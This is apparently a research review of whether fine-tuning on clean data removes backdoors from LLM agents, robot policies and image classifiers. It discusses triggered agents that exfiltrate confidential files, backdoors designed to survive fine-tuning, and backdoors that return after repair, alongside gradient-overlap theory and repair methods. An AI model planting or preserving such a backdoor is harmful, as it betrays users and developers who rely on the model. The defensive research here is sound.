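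The formula assumes that encounters are independent and equally likely to set off the backdoor. This is roughly true when many agents come across the trigger in a popular code library during unrelated tasks, but not when one agent keeps rereading the same file. In the extreme case, 40% of situations always set off the backdoor and the rest never do, so five encounters in the same situation carry a 40% risk instead of the 92% the formula gives.

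This extreme case is relevant because Zhan and colleagues had the model write its most likely next token at every point, so it would give the same reply each time it saw the same text. This also means that ASR can miss large changes in the backdoor's strength. If the probability that the model starts the upload command falls from 99% before fine-tuning to 51% after it, the attack counts as a success both times. If the probability falls to 49% and another reply becomes more likely, the attack counts as a failure. In everyday use, many agents choose their tokens partly at random, and such an agent would still start the command about half the time.

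As in the Decision Transformer test, near misses count as failed attacks, even when a reply sends a different confidential file to the attacker's address, which could be just as damaging.

### Agents that kept nearly the whole backdoor

In 2024, Wang, Xue and colleagues found clean fine-tuning much less effective at removing backdoors. They backdoored agents for operating systems and online shopping, then fine-tuned them on clean data using QLoRA, a form of low-rank adaptation that needs less memory. The attack success rate was still at least 90% in all twelve tests, and the share of correct steps without the trigger barely changed.

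They probably used far less clean data than Zhan and colleagues, who used 5,000 records. The percentages they report are consistent with test sets of about 20 operating-system tasks and 36 shopping tasks. The test data made up a tenth of the total and the clean fine-tuning data three tenths, which implies about 60 and 110 clean records respectively.

The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for the results of Boisvert and colleagues, who fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean samples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on customer-service tasks and at 100% on web browsing, while ordinary task success improved at first. For customer service, only 70 of the samples came from the airline tasks used in the test, and up to 4,930 were general examples of tool use. But the web-browsing samples came from the same source as the data used to plant the backdoor, with the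 poisoned samples removed, and fine-tuning on them didn't remove the backdoor either.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies count successful attacks. Zhan and colleagues look at one reply, whereas Boisvert and colleagues count a success if the agent takes the attacker's action at any point during the task. If an agent has a 20% chance of obeying the trigger at each step and the trigger stays in view for 12 independent steps, it has a 93% chance of obeying at least once. The same backdoor could therefore have an attack success rate of 20% in one study and over 90% in the other. Reporting both measures for the same agent would show how much of the gap this explains.

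### Backdoors designed to last

All of these attacks are fairly simple. Zhan and colleagues also tested a backdoor they designed to survive clean fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning in the main experiment, its attack success rate was 74% on the 7B model, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor. The rates were 21% and 8% on the 3B model, and 37% and 7% on the 30B model. The fine-tuned agents fixed about as many bugs with either backdoor.

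In the earlier experiment, this attack's ASR on the 3B model after fine-tuning was 74%, not 21%. However, 470 of the clean records that the attacker used to prepare the backdoor in that experiment were also in the developer's fine-tuning data. An attacker would not normally have this advantage, so 21% is probably more realistic.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) designed another lasting backdoor and tested it on three small language models that label text as positive or negative. After fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task and then on other tasks, the backdoor kept at least 99% of its original ASR on every model. The ASR of an ordinary backdoor on one of these models fell from 87% to 2%.

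The lasting backdoor was much less effective in the earlier experiment, where Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their coding agent. Its ASR after fine-tuning was 52%, only 12 points above the ordinary backdoor's. A backdoor that survives one kind of fine-tuning may therefore be much weaker after another. Developers still can't rely on tests of ordinary backdoors, because they don't know which kind their agent has.

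### Whether the skill and the backdoor fade together

Fine-tuning a model on new tasks often makes it worse at old ones, and it might also forget a backdoor tied to an old task. Cui and colleagues tested this with their lasting backdoor, which makes the model refuse to answer when the trigger appears. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths and programming in three ways: updating all the weights, updating all the weights with 2,000 clean examples of the old task mixed in, and freezing some of the weights.

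| Fine-tuning on new tasks | ASR | Accuracy on old task | Maths accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 94.3% | – | – |
| All weights, no old examples | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with old examples | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Without examples of the old task, the model lost part of the skill and part of the backdoor. Random guessing would score about 50% on the old task. The model's accuracy fell from 44 points above chance to 31, so it kept 70% of the skill, along with 67% of the backdoor. These percentages are very close, but that may be a coincidence, since they come from one model and one attack.

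Mixing in clean, trigger-free examples of the old task kept the backdoor at full strength. Freezing weights also preserved the skill and the backdoor, but the model learned little programming. Developers who try to keep the old skill may therefore preserve the backdoor too. Even if they let the skill decline, the trigger still activates the backdoor two thirds of the time.

Ordinary backdoors can weaken without any loss of skill. In another experiment by Cui and colleagues, clean fine-tuning on the old task cut one backdoor's ASR from 87% to 4%, while accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.0%. The two smaller coding agents also got better at fixing bugs as their backdoors weakened. Cui and colleagues designed their own attack so that training on the clean task would also strengthen the backdoor, which probably explains why the skill and the backdoor faded together under that attack. A developer therefore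 can't tell whether a backdoor has survived by checking whether the model has kept its old skills.

An agent can also stop performing a backdoor's action while still recognising its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* studies a defence that trains a second, known backdoor into a tool-using agent to try to displace the first. In 100 cases where the second backdoor took hold, the defence erased the original 56 times and left it fully working 15 times. In another 19 cases, the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer took the original action. In eight of those, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time.

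The 56% is weak evidence of how often clean data alone would work, because this training includes a second backdoor. But the result shows that an agent can stop taking one harmful action and still respond to the trigger with another.

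## Why clean trajectories can leave the triggered behaviour in place

Clean trajectories never show the right action under the trigger, so fine-tuning on them can weaken a backdoor only by changing weights that the ordinary and triggered behaviour share. In a simple linear policy, the backdoor has its own weight, which clean data never changes. In a neural network, the effect depends on how much the two behaviours overlap and how much the policy still has to learn from the clean data. The linear result is proven, but applying it to real policies is partly conjecture.

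### A linear policy that no clean data can repair

Take a policy whose action is a single number,

$$\hat a = w\cdot s + v\,t,$$

where $s$ is the ordinary state, $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $w$ and $v$ are learned weights. Fine-tuning reduces the squared error $\tfrac12(\hat a - a)^2$, where $a$ is the recorded action. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w} = (\hat a - a)\,s, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v} = (\hat a - a)\,t .$$

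Every clean sample has $t = 0$, so the gradient for $v$ is zero however large the error is, and fine-tuning leaves $v$ unchanged no matter how many clean samples it uses.

Fine-tuning can still move the triggered action, because it changes $w$. Suppose $s = 1$, $w = 0.2$ and $v = 0.8$, so the policy outputs 0.2 without the trigger and 1.0 with it. If fine-tuning on clean data lowers $w$ to 0.05, the outputs become 0.05 and 0.85. With a target action of 1.0 and a tolerance of 0.1, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 100% to 0%, but the trigger still adds 0.8 to the action.

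Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, does reduce $v$. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies $v$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $n$ steps

$$v_n = (1-\eta\lambda)^n\, v_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}\, v_0 .$$

The table applies this to 50,000 steps, the length of the BAFFLE fine-tuning.

| $\eta\lambda$ | Share of $v$ left after 50,000 steps | Steps needed to halve $v$ |
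|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 61% | about 69,000 |
| $3\times10^{-8}$ | 99.85% | about 23 million |

A learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ with a decay of $10^{-4}$ gives the smaller value. Only the number of steps matters here, so more clean data would not speed up the decay.

Some versions of Adam would shrink $v$ much faster. They add the weight decay term to the gradient and then rescale the total, so a weight that receives no other gradient moves by nearly a full learning rate per step. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, a $v$ of 0.8 would lose most of its value within several thousand steps. This effect probably matters little in a real network, where most weights also receive gradients from the clean data.

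### Shared weights in a neural network

Most triggers use inputs that also carry ordinary observations. BAFFLE's white patch changes pixels that otherwise show part of the scene, and the network processes the patch and the scene with the same weights. Training on clean images can therefore change the response to the patch.

To see by how much, let $\pi_\theta(x)$ be one component of the network's action for input $x$, with weights $\theta$. Let $e_i = a_i - \pi_\theta(x_i)$ be the remaining error on clean sample $i$. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by $\eta\sum_i e_i \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x_i)$, so the output at a triggered input $z$ changes by approximately

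$$\Delta\pi(z) \approx \eta \sum_i e_i\, k(z, x_i), \qquad k(z,x) = \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x) .$$

The quantity $k$ measures how much the two gradients overlap. If $k$ is large, a weight change that raises the output at $x$ also raises it at $z$. This approximation is accurate for small steps, whatever the network's architecture.

The sum is close to zero if the gradients barely overlap, or if the policy already fits the clean data, so the errors $e_i$ are small. A good backdoor makes small errors likely, because the attacker wants the policy to behave normally without the trigger. Positive and negative terms can also cancel.

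Overlap alone does not guarantee a repair, though. In the linear policy, the overlap between a triggered state $s$ and a clean state $s_i$ is $s\cdot s_i$, which is usually not zero. But the same state without the trigger has exactly the same overlap, so both outputs move together. The difference that the trigger makes changes by

$$\Delta\big[\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\big] \approx \eta \sum_i e_i\,\big[k(s+\delta, x_i) - k(s, x_i)\big],$$

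where $\delta$ is the trigger. To weaken the backdoor, clean samples have to affect the triggered and ordinary versions of a state differently, and in the right direction.

A clean update can strengthen a backdoor, depending on the update's direction. Zhan and colleagues describe the change using two losses, one for clean behaviour and one that is low when the backdoor works. A clean step changes the backdoor loss by about $-\eta\, G_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot G_{\mathrm{cl}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses. If the dot product is positive, training on clean data also lowers the backdoor loss, and greater overlap between the gradients would then make the backdoor last longer.

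### Forgetting as overlap times error

Research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, uses the same calculation. Those researchers want to prevent forgetting, whereas a developer with a backdoored policy wants to cause it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) measures forgetting by the squared change in the network's outputs on the old task's inputs. To calculate this change, the paper assumes that the gradients stay fixed during training, which makes the network linear in its weights. The matrix of gradient overlaps is then called the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

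Under that assumption, the formula covers a whole training run instead of one step. For a single round of fine-tuning, their result implies

$$\Delta\pi(z) = k(z,X)\,\big[K+\lambda I\big]^{-1}\,\tilde y,$$

where $X$ is the set of clean inputs, $K$ contains their overlaps with each other, and $\tilde y$ contains the errors before fine-tuning. The inverse accounts for repetition, so a thousand nearly identical samples with consistent labels teach the network little more than one of them would.

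Doan and colleagues measure the overlap by the angles between the directions in which the old and new tasks can move the outputs. The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Their upper bound on forgetting multiplies the squared cosines by the squared remaining error, so the bound is zero if either the cosines or the error are zero. Their $\lambda$, which they call weight decay, penalises movement away from the earlier weights. It therefore preserves the backdoor, whereas ordinary weight decay would gradually shrink it.

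In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) apply this formula to backdoored image classifiers. They argue that clean fine-tuning removes little of the backdoor because the classifier already gets most clean images right. In ten separate runs, they retrained a model with 92% accuracy and a 99% ASR for one pass over 1,000 clean images, or about four updates. They gave random wrong labels to 100 of the images in one run, 200 in the next, and so on up to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero, with ASR falling slightly faster.

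The experiment shows that training on images without the trigger can destroy a backdoor if the errors are large enough, so the gradients must have overlapped in that model. It doesn't show that small errors are the only reason plain fine-tuning fails, because wrong labels also change the direction of the weight updates.

Their proposed repair follows the wrong labels with training on correct ones, to bring back accuracy without the backdoor. The formula doesn't fully explain why this works. If both stages used the same images and trained until they fitted the labels exactly, with $\lambda = 0$, the total change at a triggered input would be

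$$k(z,X)K^{-1}\big[(y_{\text{wrong}} - y_{\text{before}}) + (y_{\text{right}} - y_{\text{wrong}})\big] = k(z,X)K^{-1}\big(y_{\text{right}} - y_{\text{before}}\big),$$

which is exactly what plain fine-tuning would give. Zhu and colleagues use different images for the two stages and stop each one early, so the wrong labels need not cancel in practice. Still, their success probably owes something to changes in the gradients themselves, which the theory assumes away.

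There is less direct evidence about overlap in backdoored policies. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier research that identified perpendicular gradients for the backdoor and the ordinary task as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. It is not known whether this holds for a robot policy, but a researcher who planted the backdoor could compute the overlaps and errors before fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues do not report the overlaps or the errors.

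The fixed-gradient assumption is also doubtful for reinforcement learning. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that NTK analysis normally relies on assumptions that conflict with common reinforcement-learning training. The one-step formula still holds for a sufficiently small update, but using it to predict the effect of 50,000 steps is conjecture.

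### Triggers made of ordinary values

The argument so far assumes that clean data contain nothing like the trigger. This is reasonable for a white patch or a magenta sphere, but less so for the triggers on BAFFLE's simulated robots. To make the trigger less conspicuous, Gong and colleagues set three velocity readings to their medians from the clean dataset. In normal use, all three of a robot's readings may occasionally be close to those values.

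Such states are useful for repair. The backdoored policy takes a bad action there, the clean record shows a good one, and the gradient should overlap strongly with the gradient at a triggered state. If a share $p$ of clean states falls close enough to the trigger to set off the backdoor, $n$ samples contain about $np$ corrections. With $p = 10^{-4}$:

| Clean samples | Expected corrections | Chance of none, if samples are independent |
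|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

The first row corresponds to ten full-length Half-Cheetah trajectories and the second to the clean data in BAFFLE's Half-Cheetah test. A $p$ of $10^{-4}$ is a guess, but not an absurd one. It would result if each of the three readings independently fell close enough to its trigger value about 4.6% of the time, since $0.046^3 \approx 10^{-4}$. Real joint velocities are not independent, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

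Samples from one trajectory are not independent either. If the robot stays near the trigger values for ten steps at a time, 100,000 samples contain an average of one such visit instead of ten separate ones, and the chance of no corrections rises back to about 37%. Repeated passes through the data add updates from each correction but don't show the policy any other body positions in which the trigger might appear.

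A backdoor that ordinary states can set off should also activate by accident in normal use. At $p = 10^{-4}$, this would happen about once every ten episodes of 1,000 steps, and one bad step usually reduces the return so little that a developer would not notice.

The same calculation shows why clean records didn't prevent the backdoor during the original training. BAFFLE's poisoned Half-Cheetah dataset has 100,000 poisoned records and 900,000 clean ones, of which about 90 would be near the trigger. The poisoned records would outnumber those 90 by about 1,100 to one. Fine-tuning data has no poisoned records, so the few clean records near the trigger might have more effect.

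Fine-tuning recovered more of the loss on Half-Cheetah than on Hopper, even though Hopper had about twice as many clean records. The reason is uncertain. Near-trigger states may be rarer on Hopper, or the network may not generalise from those states to the trigger. The trigger may combine ordinary velocities with a body position in which they never occur, and the network could detect that mismatch. Because the datasets are public and the trigger is known, counting the near-trigger states would show whether they are rarer on Hopper.

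### Inflated values after clean updates

Value-based methods add another way for the backdoor to survive. Poisoned training gives the bad action $a_w$ a high value estimate $Q$ in the triggered state $s+\delta$. A clean update changes the estimate for a recorded state and action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next recorded state. If the estimates were stored in a table, clean updates would never touch the entry for $(s+\delta, a_w)$. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, prove that estimates for state–action pairs missing from the data keep their initial values in this case. Here the initial value is the one that the attacker's data produced.

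Correcting the rewards would not necessarily fix the value the critic assigns to the bad action. Gong and colleagues set the false reward at the 75th percentile of the clean rewards, which is not especially high. But their method changes only a record's state, action and reward, and seems in most cases to leave the next state unchanged. The critic then learns that the bad action leads to the good state that actually followed the original action.

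In an invented example, the false reward is 5 and the next state is worth 400 after discounting, so the critic learns a value of 405 for the bad action. If that action really makes the robot fall, its true value might be 50. Even with the correct reward of 3, the learned value would be 403. Clean fine-tuning can improve the estimate for the next state, but it never corrects the false link between the bad action and that state.

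In a network, the estimate can move through shared weights. Achiam and colleagues derive the first-order change,

$$\Delta Q(z,b) \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[k\big((z,b),(s,a)\big)\,\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

for any state $z$ and action $b$, with the average taken over the training data. This is again overlap multiplied by remaining error. A policy that chooses by value depends only on the ranking, however. If the bad action has a value of 405 and the best alternative 390, a clean update that lowers both by 20 changes nothing in practice.

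*Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) notes that a network's estimate for a state–action pair will typically change even when that pair is not in the training batch. On a small test problem, the size of the change did not discernibly depend on how large that pair's own error was. Clean updates could therefore lower an inflated value by accident, or just as easily raise it.

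CQL might seem to solve the problem, because it penalises high values for actions that the dataset does not contain. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a common version of the penalty as

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}\,Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. It lowers the values of attractive actions and raises those of recorded ones, but only in states from the dataset. Kumar and colleagues chose this restriction because ordinary value training never looks up other states. During clean fine-tuning, the penalty therefore doesn't reach $s+\delta$ directly.

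The penalty could affect the triggered behaviour indirectly by lowering the value of $a_w$ in ordinary states. But it pushes each action's value down in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and $a_w$ should already have a low value in an ordinary state. If the only two actions are a good one worth 100 and $a_w$ worth 95, $a_w$ gets only 0.7% of the downward push.

The penalty may also have helped the attacker during poisoned training. In that dataset, $a_w$ is the recorded action in the triggered state, so CQL raises its value and lowers those of the alternatives. The formula implies this effect, but how much it matters in practice is unclear. With 20 triggered steps in a row, Gong and colleagues' CQL policies lost 49.5% of their performance on average, compared with 59.9% for behaviour cloning.

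Li, Tang and colleagues (*Dealing with the Unknown*, 2021) point out that most such methods have no explicit mechanism for unfamiliar states. Their own method, designed to keep robots in familiar situations, also penalises high values in states that several learned models of the environment disagree about. It was not designed to remove backdoors, but if those states resembled triggered ones, the penalty could lower the inflated value of $a_w$. However, the data contain no rewards for these states, so the action that replaces $a_w$ may not be a good one.

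Actor-critic methods have a further obstacle because clean fine-tuning trains the actor on the critic's estimates only in clean states. Even if the critic learned the correct value of $a_w$ under the trigger, no update would use that estimate to train the actor. The actor's triggered behaviour could still change through shared weights, as with behaviour cloning.

### Why some backdoors faded anyway

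Clean fine-tuning has removed backdoors in several tests, so at least one assumption must fail in those cases. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers backdoored models that classify German traffic signs, then fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. An ordinary backdoor faded slowly, and one written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass through the data. A third, built into the network's architecture, survived. Belgian signs were a new task, so the models started with large errors, contrary to the assumption that they already fitted the clean data.

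The same explanation fits the two smaller coding agents, which could fix very few bugs before clean fine-tuning and whose backdoors weakened during it. Their triggered inputs were also mostly ordinary code, so they probably overlapped somewhat with the clean data. But large errors are not always enough to weaken a backdoor. The robot models in *BadVLA* learned entirely new tasks and kept their backdoors, possibly because fine-tuning left the part containing the backdoor frozen.

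Results from speech models suggest that the attacker's choice of output also affects whether a backdoor survives. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), training the component that connects the audio encoder to the language model on clean data erased backdoors that affected speech recognition and gender and age classification, but only weakened one that affected emotion labels. The proposed explanation is that a false label is easier to remove when it clearly conflicts with the truth. A voice can plausibly sound either afraid or angry, so relearning the right label doesn't fully rule out the wrong one. If the same holds for robots, a backdoor that commands an absurd torque would be easier to remove than one that makes the robot reach for the wrong object, but this extrapolates from a hypothesis about speech.

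It isn't clear that any assumption failed for the Decision Transformer that ten trajectories repaired. Its clean return probably fell during fine-tuning, which would mean its ordinary behaviour changed, while its triggered actions stayed close to the target. In the linear example, a small shift in ordinary behaviour can reduce ASR to zero without weakening the trigger's effect. The same may have happened here, although a network is more complicated.

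The successful repair of the Walker world model probably violated a different assumption, that each update is small. Achiam and colleagues warn that at high learning rates the terms left out of the first-order formula become large. Overlap before fine-tuning is then a poor predictor of where the weights will end up. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that fine-tuning image models on all the available clean samples often left the weights in a region where the backdoor still worked. Its results suggest that moving further from the starting weights can reduce ASR without lowering accuracy. On Walker, by contrast, removing the backdoor greatly reduced clean return.

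## What sets the amount of clean data needed

No published test appears to vary the amount of clean data finely for an offline-trained policy. Riaño and colleagues come closest, testing two amounts of unstated size on a world model. The best controlled evidence comes from image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train that researchers can change one factor at a time. In one experiment, fine-tuning on all 50,000 original training images, without the poison, left a backdoor almost intact. In another, a different fine-tuning method worked with 50 images. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes.

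### Early evidence from pruning

A backdoored classifier assigns inputs containing the trigger to a class the attacker chose, and its attack success rate (ASR) is how often it does so. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studied networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, and found that triggers activate neurons that are otherwise dormant. Like the trigger's weight in the linear policy, these neurons receive no gradient from clean inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data can do little to change them.

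Pruning the dormant neurons cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. An attacker can evade pruning by making the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary inputs, but fine-tuning can then change those neurons' weights. Liu and colleagues judged neither method sufficient alone, so they combined the two. In the best case, this reduced the attack success rate to 0% with a 0.4% drop in accuracy.

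### The number of clean samples

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared three amounts of clean data. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ten different backdoors planted at a poisoning rate of 10%. BadNets puts a white square in a corner of the image, and Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image. The other names in the table are other published attacks.

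| ASR after fine-tuning | Before | 500 clean images | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| WaNet | 99% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Input-aware | 98% | 70% | 66% | 10% |
| Blended | 98% | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| SSBA | 97% | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| Trojan | 100% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Average of all ten | 96% | 48% | 39% | 33% |
| Average, sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 96% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

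With plain fine-tuning, ten times as much data lowered the average attack success rate by only 15 points. The type of backdoor mattered much more, since 500 images nearly removed BadNets and 5,000 left Blended largely working. Trojan's success rate fell to 36% with 2,500 images but returned to nearly 100% with 5,000. More data should not restore a backdoor, so single results probably vary a lot between runs.

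The comparison may also overstate the benefit of extra images. Zhu and colleagues appear to have made 100 passes through the data in batches of 256, regardless of how many images they used. That gives about 200 updates with 500 images and about 2,000 with 5,000 images, so the extra updates could explain part of the improvement.

Their own method changes how each update works. They found that plain fine-tuning barely moves the weights, and that the neurons most involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning computes the gradient at a deliberately worsened copy of the network:

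$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t+\epsilon_t).$$

Here $L$ is the error on clean images, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon_t$ is approximately the weight change, within a set limit, that increases this error most. The limit is looser for large weights, so neurons with large weights change more. With 500 images, the average ASR fell to 2%, and accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 91.1% after plain fine-tuning.

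More clean data should help remove backdoors from policies too, though perhaps as unevenly as new records seemed to help with Zhan and colleagues' coding agent.

### Learning rate and number of updates

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned classifiers on a clean version of the entire training set. After 100 passes at an ordinary learning rate, the Blended attack still had an attack success rate of 97.8%. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reports similar failures, except with BadNets.

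Higher learning rates removed backdoors faster. At 0.0001, backdoors survived 100 passes. At 0.001 they faded gradually, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one pass, but accuracy also fell. Sha and colleagues therefore designed a schedule that repeatedly raises the rate to a peak of 0.1 and lowers it again, then continues with much lower peaks. The high rates disrupt the backdoor and the low ones restore accuracy. This schedule cut the ASR of Blended to about 8%, with 93.7% accuracy. It supports the claim in their title much better than plain fine-tuning does.

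A higher learning rate could also make up for a shortage of data. With 10,000 clean images, the schedule cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 4.4%, but with 5,000 images the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made 5,000 images enough against almost all the attacks, although it lowered one model's accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Halving the data also halves the number of updates in each pass, so the sudden failure at 5,000 images may be partly due to fewer updates at high learning rates.

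Learning rate is the factor most likely to matter for policies as it did for the classifiers and the world model. Removing the backdoor may reduce a policy's clean performance much more than a classifier's, though, since the successful repair of the world model lowered clean return by about a third, while the classifiers lost a few points of accuracy.

### The poisoning rate

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that backdoors planted with fewer poisoned samples were harder to remove. They planted four backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and held back 1,000 clean images for repair.

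Plain fine-tuning removed BadNets, Blended and SSBA when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data, but generally failed at 5% or less. At 1%, BadNets kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could remove the fourth attack, which leaves every training label correct, even at 5%. The pattern was similar on two other networks and on traffic signs.

Their explanation concerns the features that the network computes just before choosing a class. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed a separate group, so a change to the last layer could separate them from the attacker's target class. At 1%, they were mixed in with that class's ordinary images, so a last layer that recognises the class correctly would accept the triggered images too. The direct evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one attack's features, and such plots can distort distances.

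Zhu and colleagues' results contradict a simple threshold at a 10% poisoning rate. At that rate, after fine-tuning on 2,500 images, Blended attacks still succeeded 82% of the time and SSBA attacks 90%. Min and colleagues removed both backdoors, apparently with fewer images, but they also tried learning rates up to three times as high, and their Blended trigger was twice as strong. These differences may explain the disagreement. Even so, a developer can't count on a heavily poisoned model being easy to repair.

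It is uncertain whether the poisoning rate has the same effect in policies. Gong and colleagues' backdoors survived on Hopper at a poisoning rate of 10%. A policy also outputs torques instead of a class, so triggered states might keep distinct features at any poisoning rate if the robot rarely takes the attacker's action. Light poisoning may also plant a weak backdoor. At the lowest poisoning rate, SSBA had an ASR of only 50% even before repair, so its low ASR afterwards is unimpressive. A fair test on policies would compare backdoors that are equally strong before fine-tuning.

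### Which layers the developer trains

Min and colleagues also compared ways of updating the network. The table shows their results, averaged over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Train the last layer only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Train all layers | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Reset the last layer, train all layers | 93.6% | 52.6% |
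| Reset and freeze the last layer, train the rest | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Freezing a randomly reset last layer forces the earlier layers to produce new features that fit it. This weakened the backdoor most but cost about 3 points of accuracy. The method they recommend, feature shift tuning, resets the last layer, trains the whole network and minimises

$$L + \alpha\, w\cdot w_{\text{old}},$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the new last layer, $w_{\text{old}}$ those of the backdoored one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The length of $w$ stays fixed, so the penalty pushes the new layer to point in a different direction from the old one. Over a wider set of attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5% and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. With only 50 clean images, ASR was still below 2%.

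Sha and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into features for other people's classifiers. Training only a new classifier on top of the encoder left ASR at 99.8%. Updating the encoder as well lowered ASR to 12.7% within one pass.

The choice of layers should matter for policies too. Resetting the last layer is riskier for a robot, however, because the policy has to relearn torques precisely enough to keep the robot balanced. With an actor-critic method, the developer could instead reset the critic, which would discard the inflated value it assigns to the attacker's action, but the actor could still respond to the trigger.

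### Similarity to the original data

Tests on robot models gave conflicting results on whether learning a new task removes more of a backdoor. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers backdoored on CIFAR-100 on a different dataset, CIFAR-10. For BadNets, the attack success rate fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one pass and was still around 20% after 20 passes. Plain fine-tuning removed backdoors poorly when the clean data came from the original dataset.

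The new task also required a new output layer, which could explain much of the difference. Min and colleagues kept the task the same and reset only that layer before fine-tuning. For the BadNets attack, the reset lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 99.8% to 16.7% at a 1% poisoning rate, but only from 99.1% to 79.3% at 0.5%.

A robot usually has the same joints when it learns a new task, so its policy can keep its output layer. Fine-tuning on a new dataset may therefore help policies less than it helps classifiers. Training on trajectories from another task is also likely to reduce clean return on the original task.

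### Backdoors that come back

Like some of the tool-using agents, a repaired classifier may still detect a trigger that no longer controls its output. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this by briefly retraining repaired models, making five passes through 1,000 images. The number of poisoned images in this set was less than 1% of the number used in the original attack.

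In this test, models that had never had a backdoor kept a low attack success rate (ASR), but the backdoor quickly returned in models repaired by all the standard methods tested, including sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Models repaired by feature shift tuning, which had needed very little clean data, regained an average ASR of about 85%.

Min and colleagues found one repair that lasted, which was to fine-tune on triggered images with the correct labels. This requires knowing the trigger. In their main CIFAR-10 test, ASR was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the brief retraining. They also mixed the weights of repaired and backdoored models in different proportions. For the ordinary repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the model trained on triggered images, ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored share exceeded 80%, which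 suggests that the ordinary repairs had stopped too close to the backdoored weights.

They then developed a repair that doesn't need the true trigger. It estimates the trigger from the model, then computes updates at weights moved partway back towards the backdoored ones. The attack success rate after retraining averaged 4.5% in the same test, and accuracy fell by about 2 points.

Sha and colleagues compared how quickly repaired and clean models learn a backdoor from poisoned data. With 10% poisoned data, a repaired BadNets model reached an ASR of 93.5% within two passes, whereas a clean model needed seven to reach a similar level. With 0.1% poisoned data, the model repaired with their learning-rate schedule had regained only 2.3% after three passes. A repair may therefore withstand slight contamination but fail when more of the data is poisoned.

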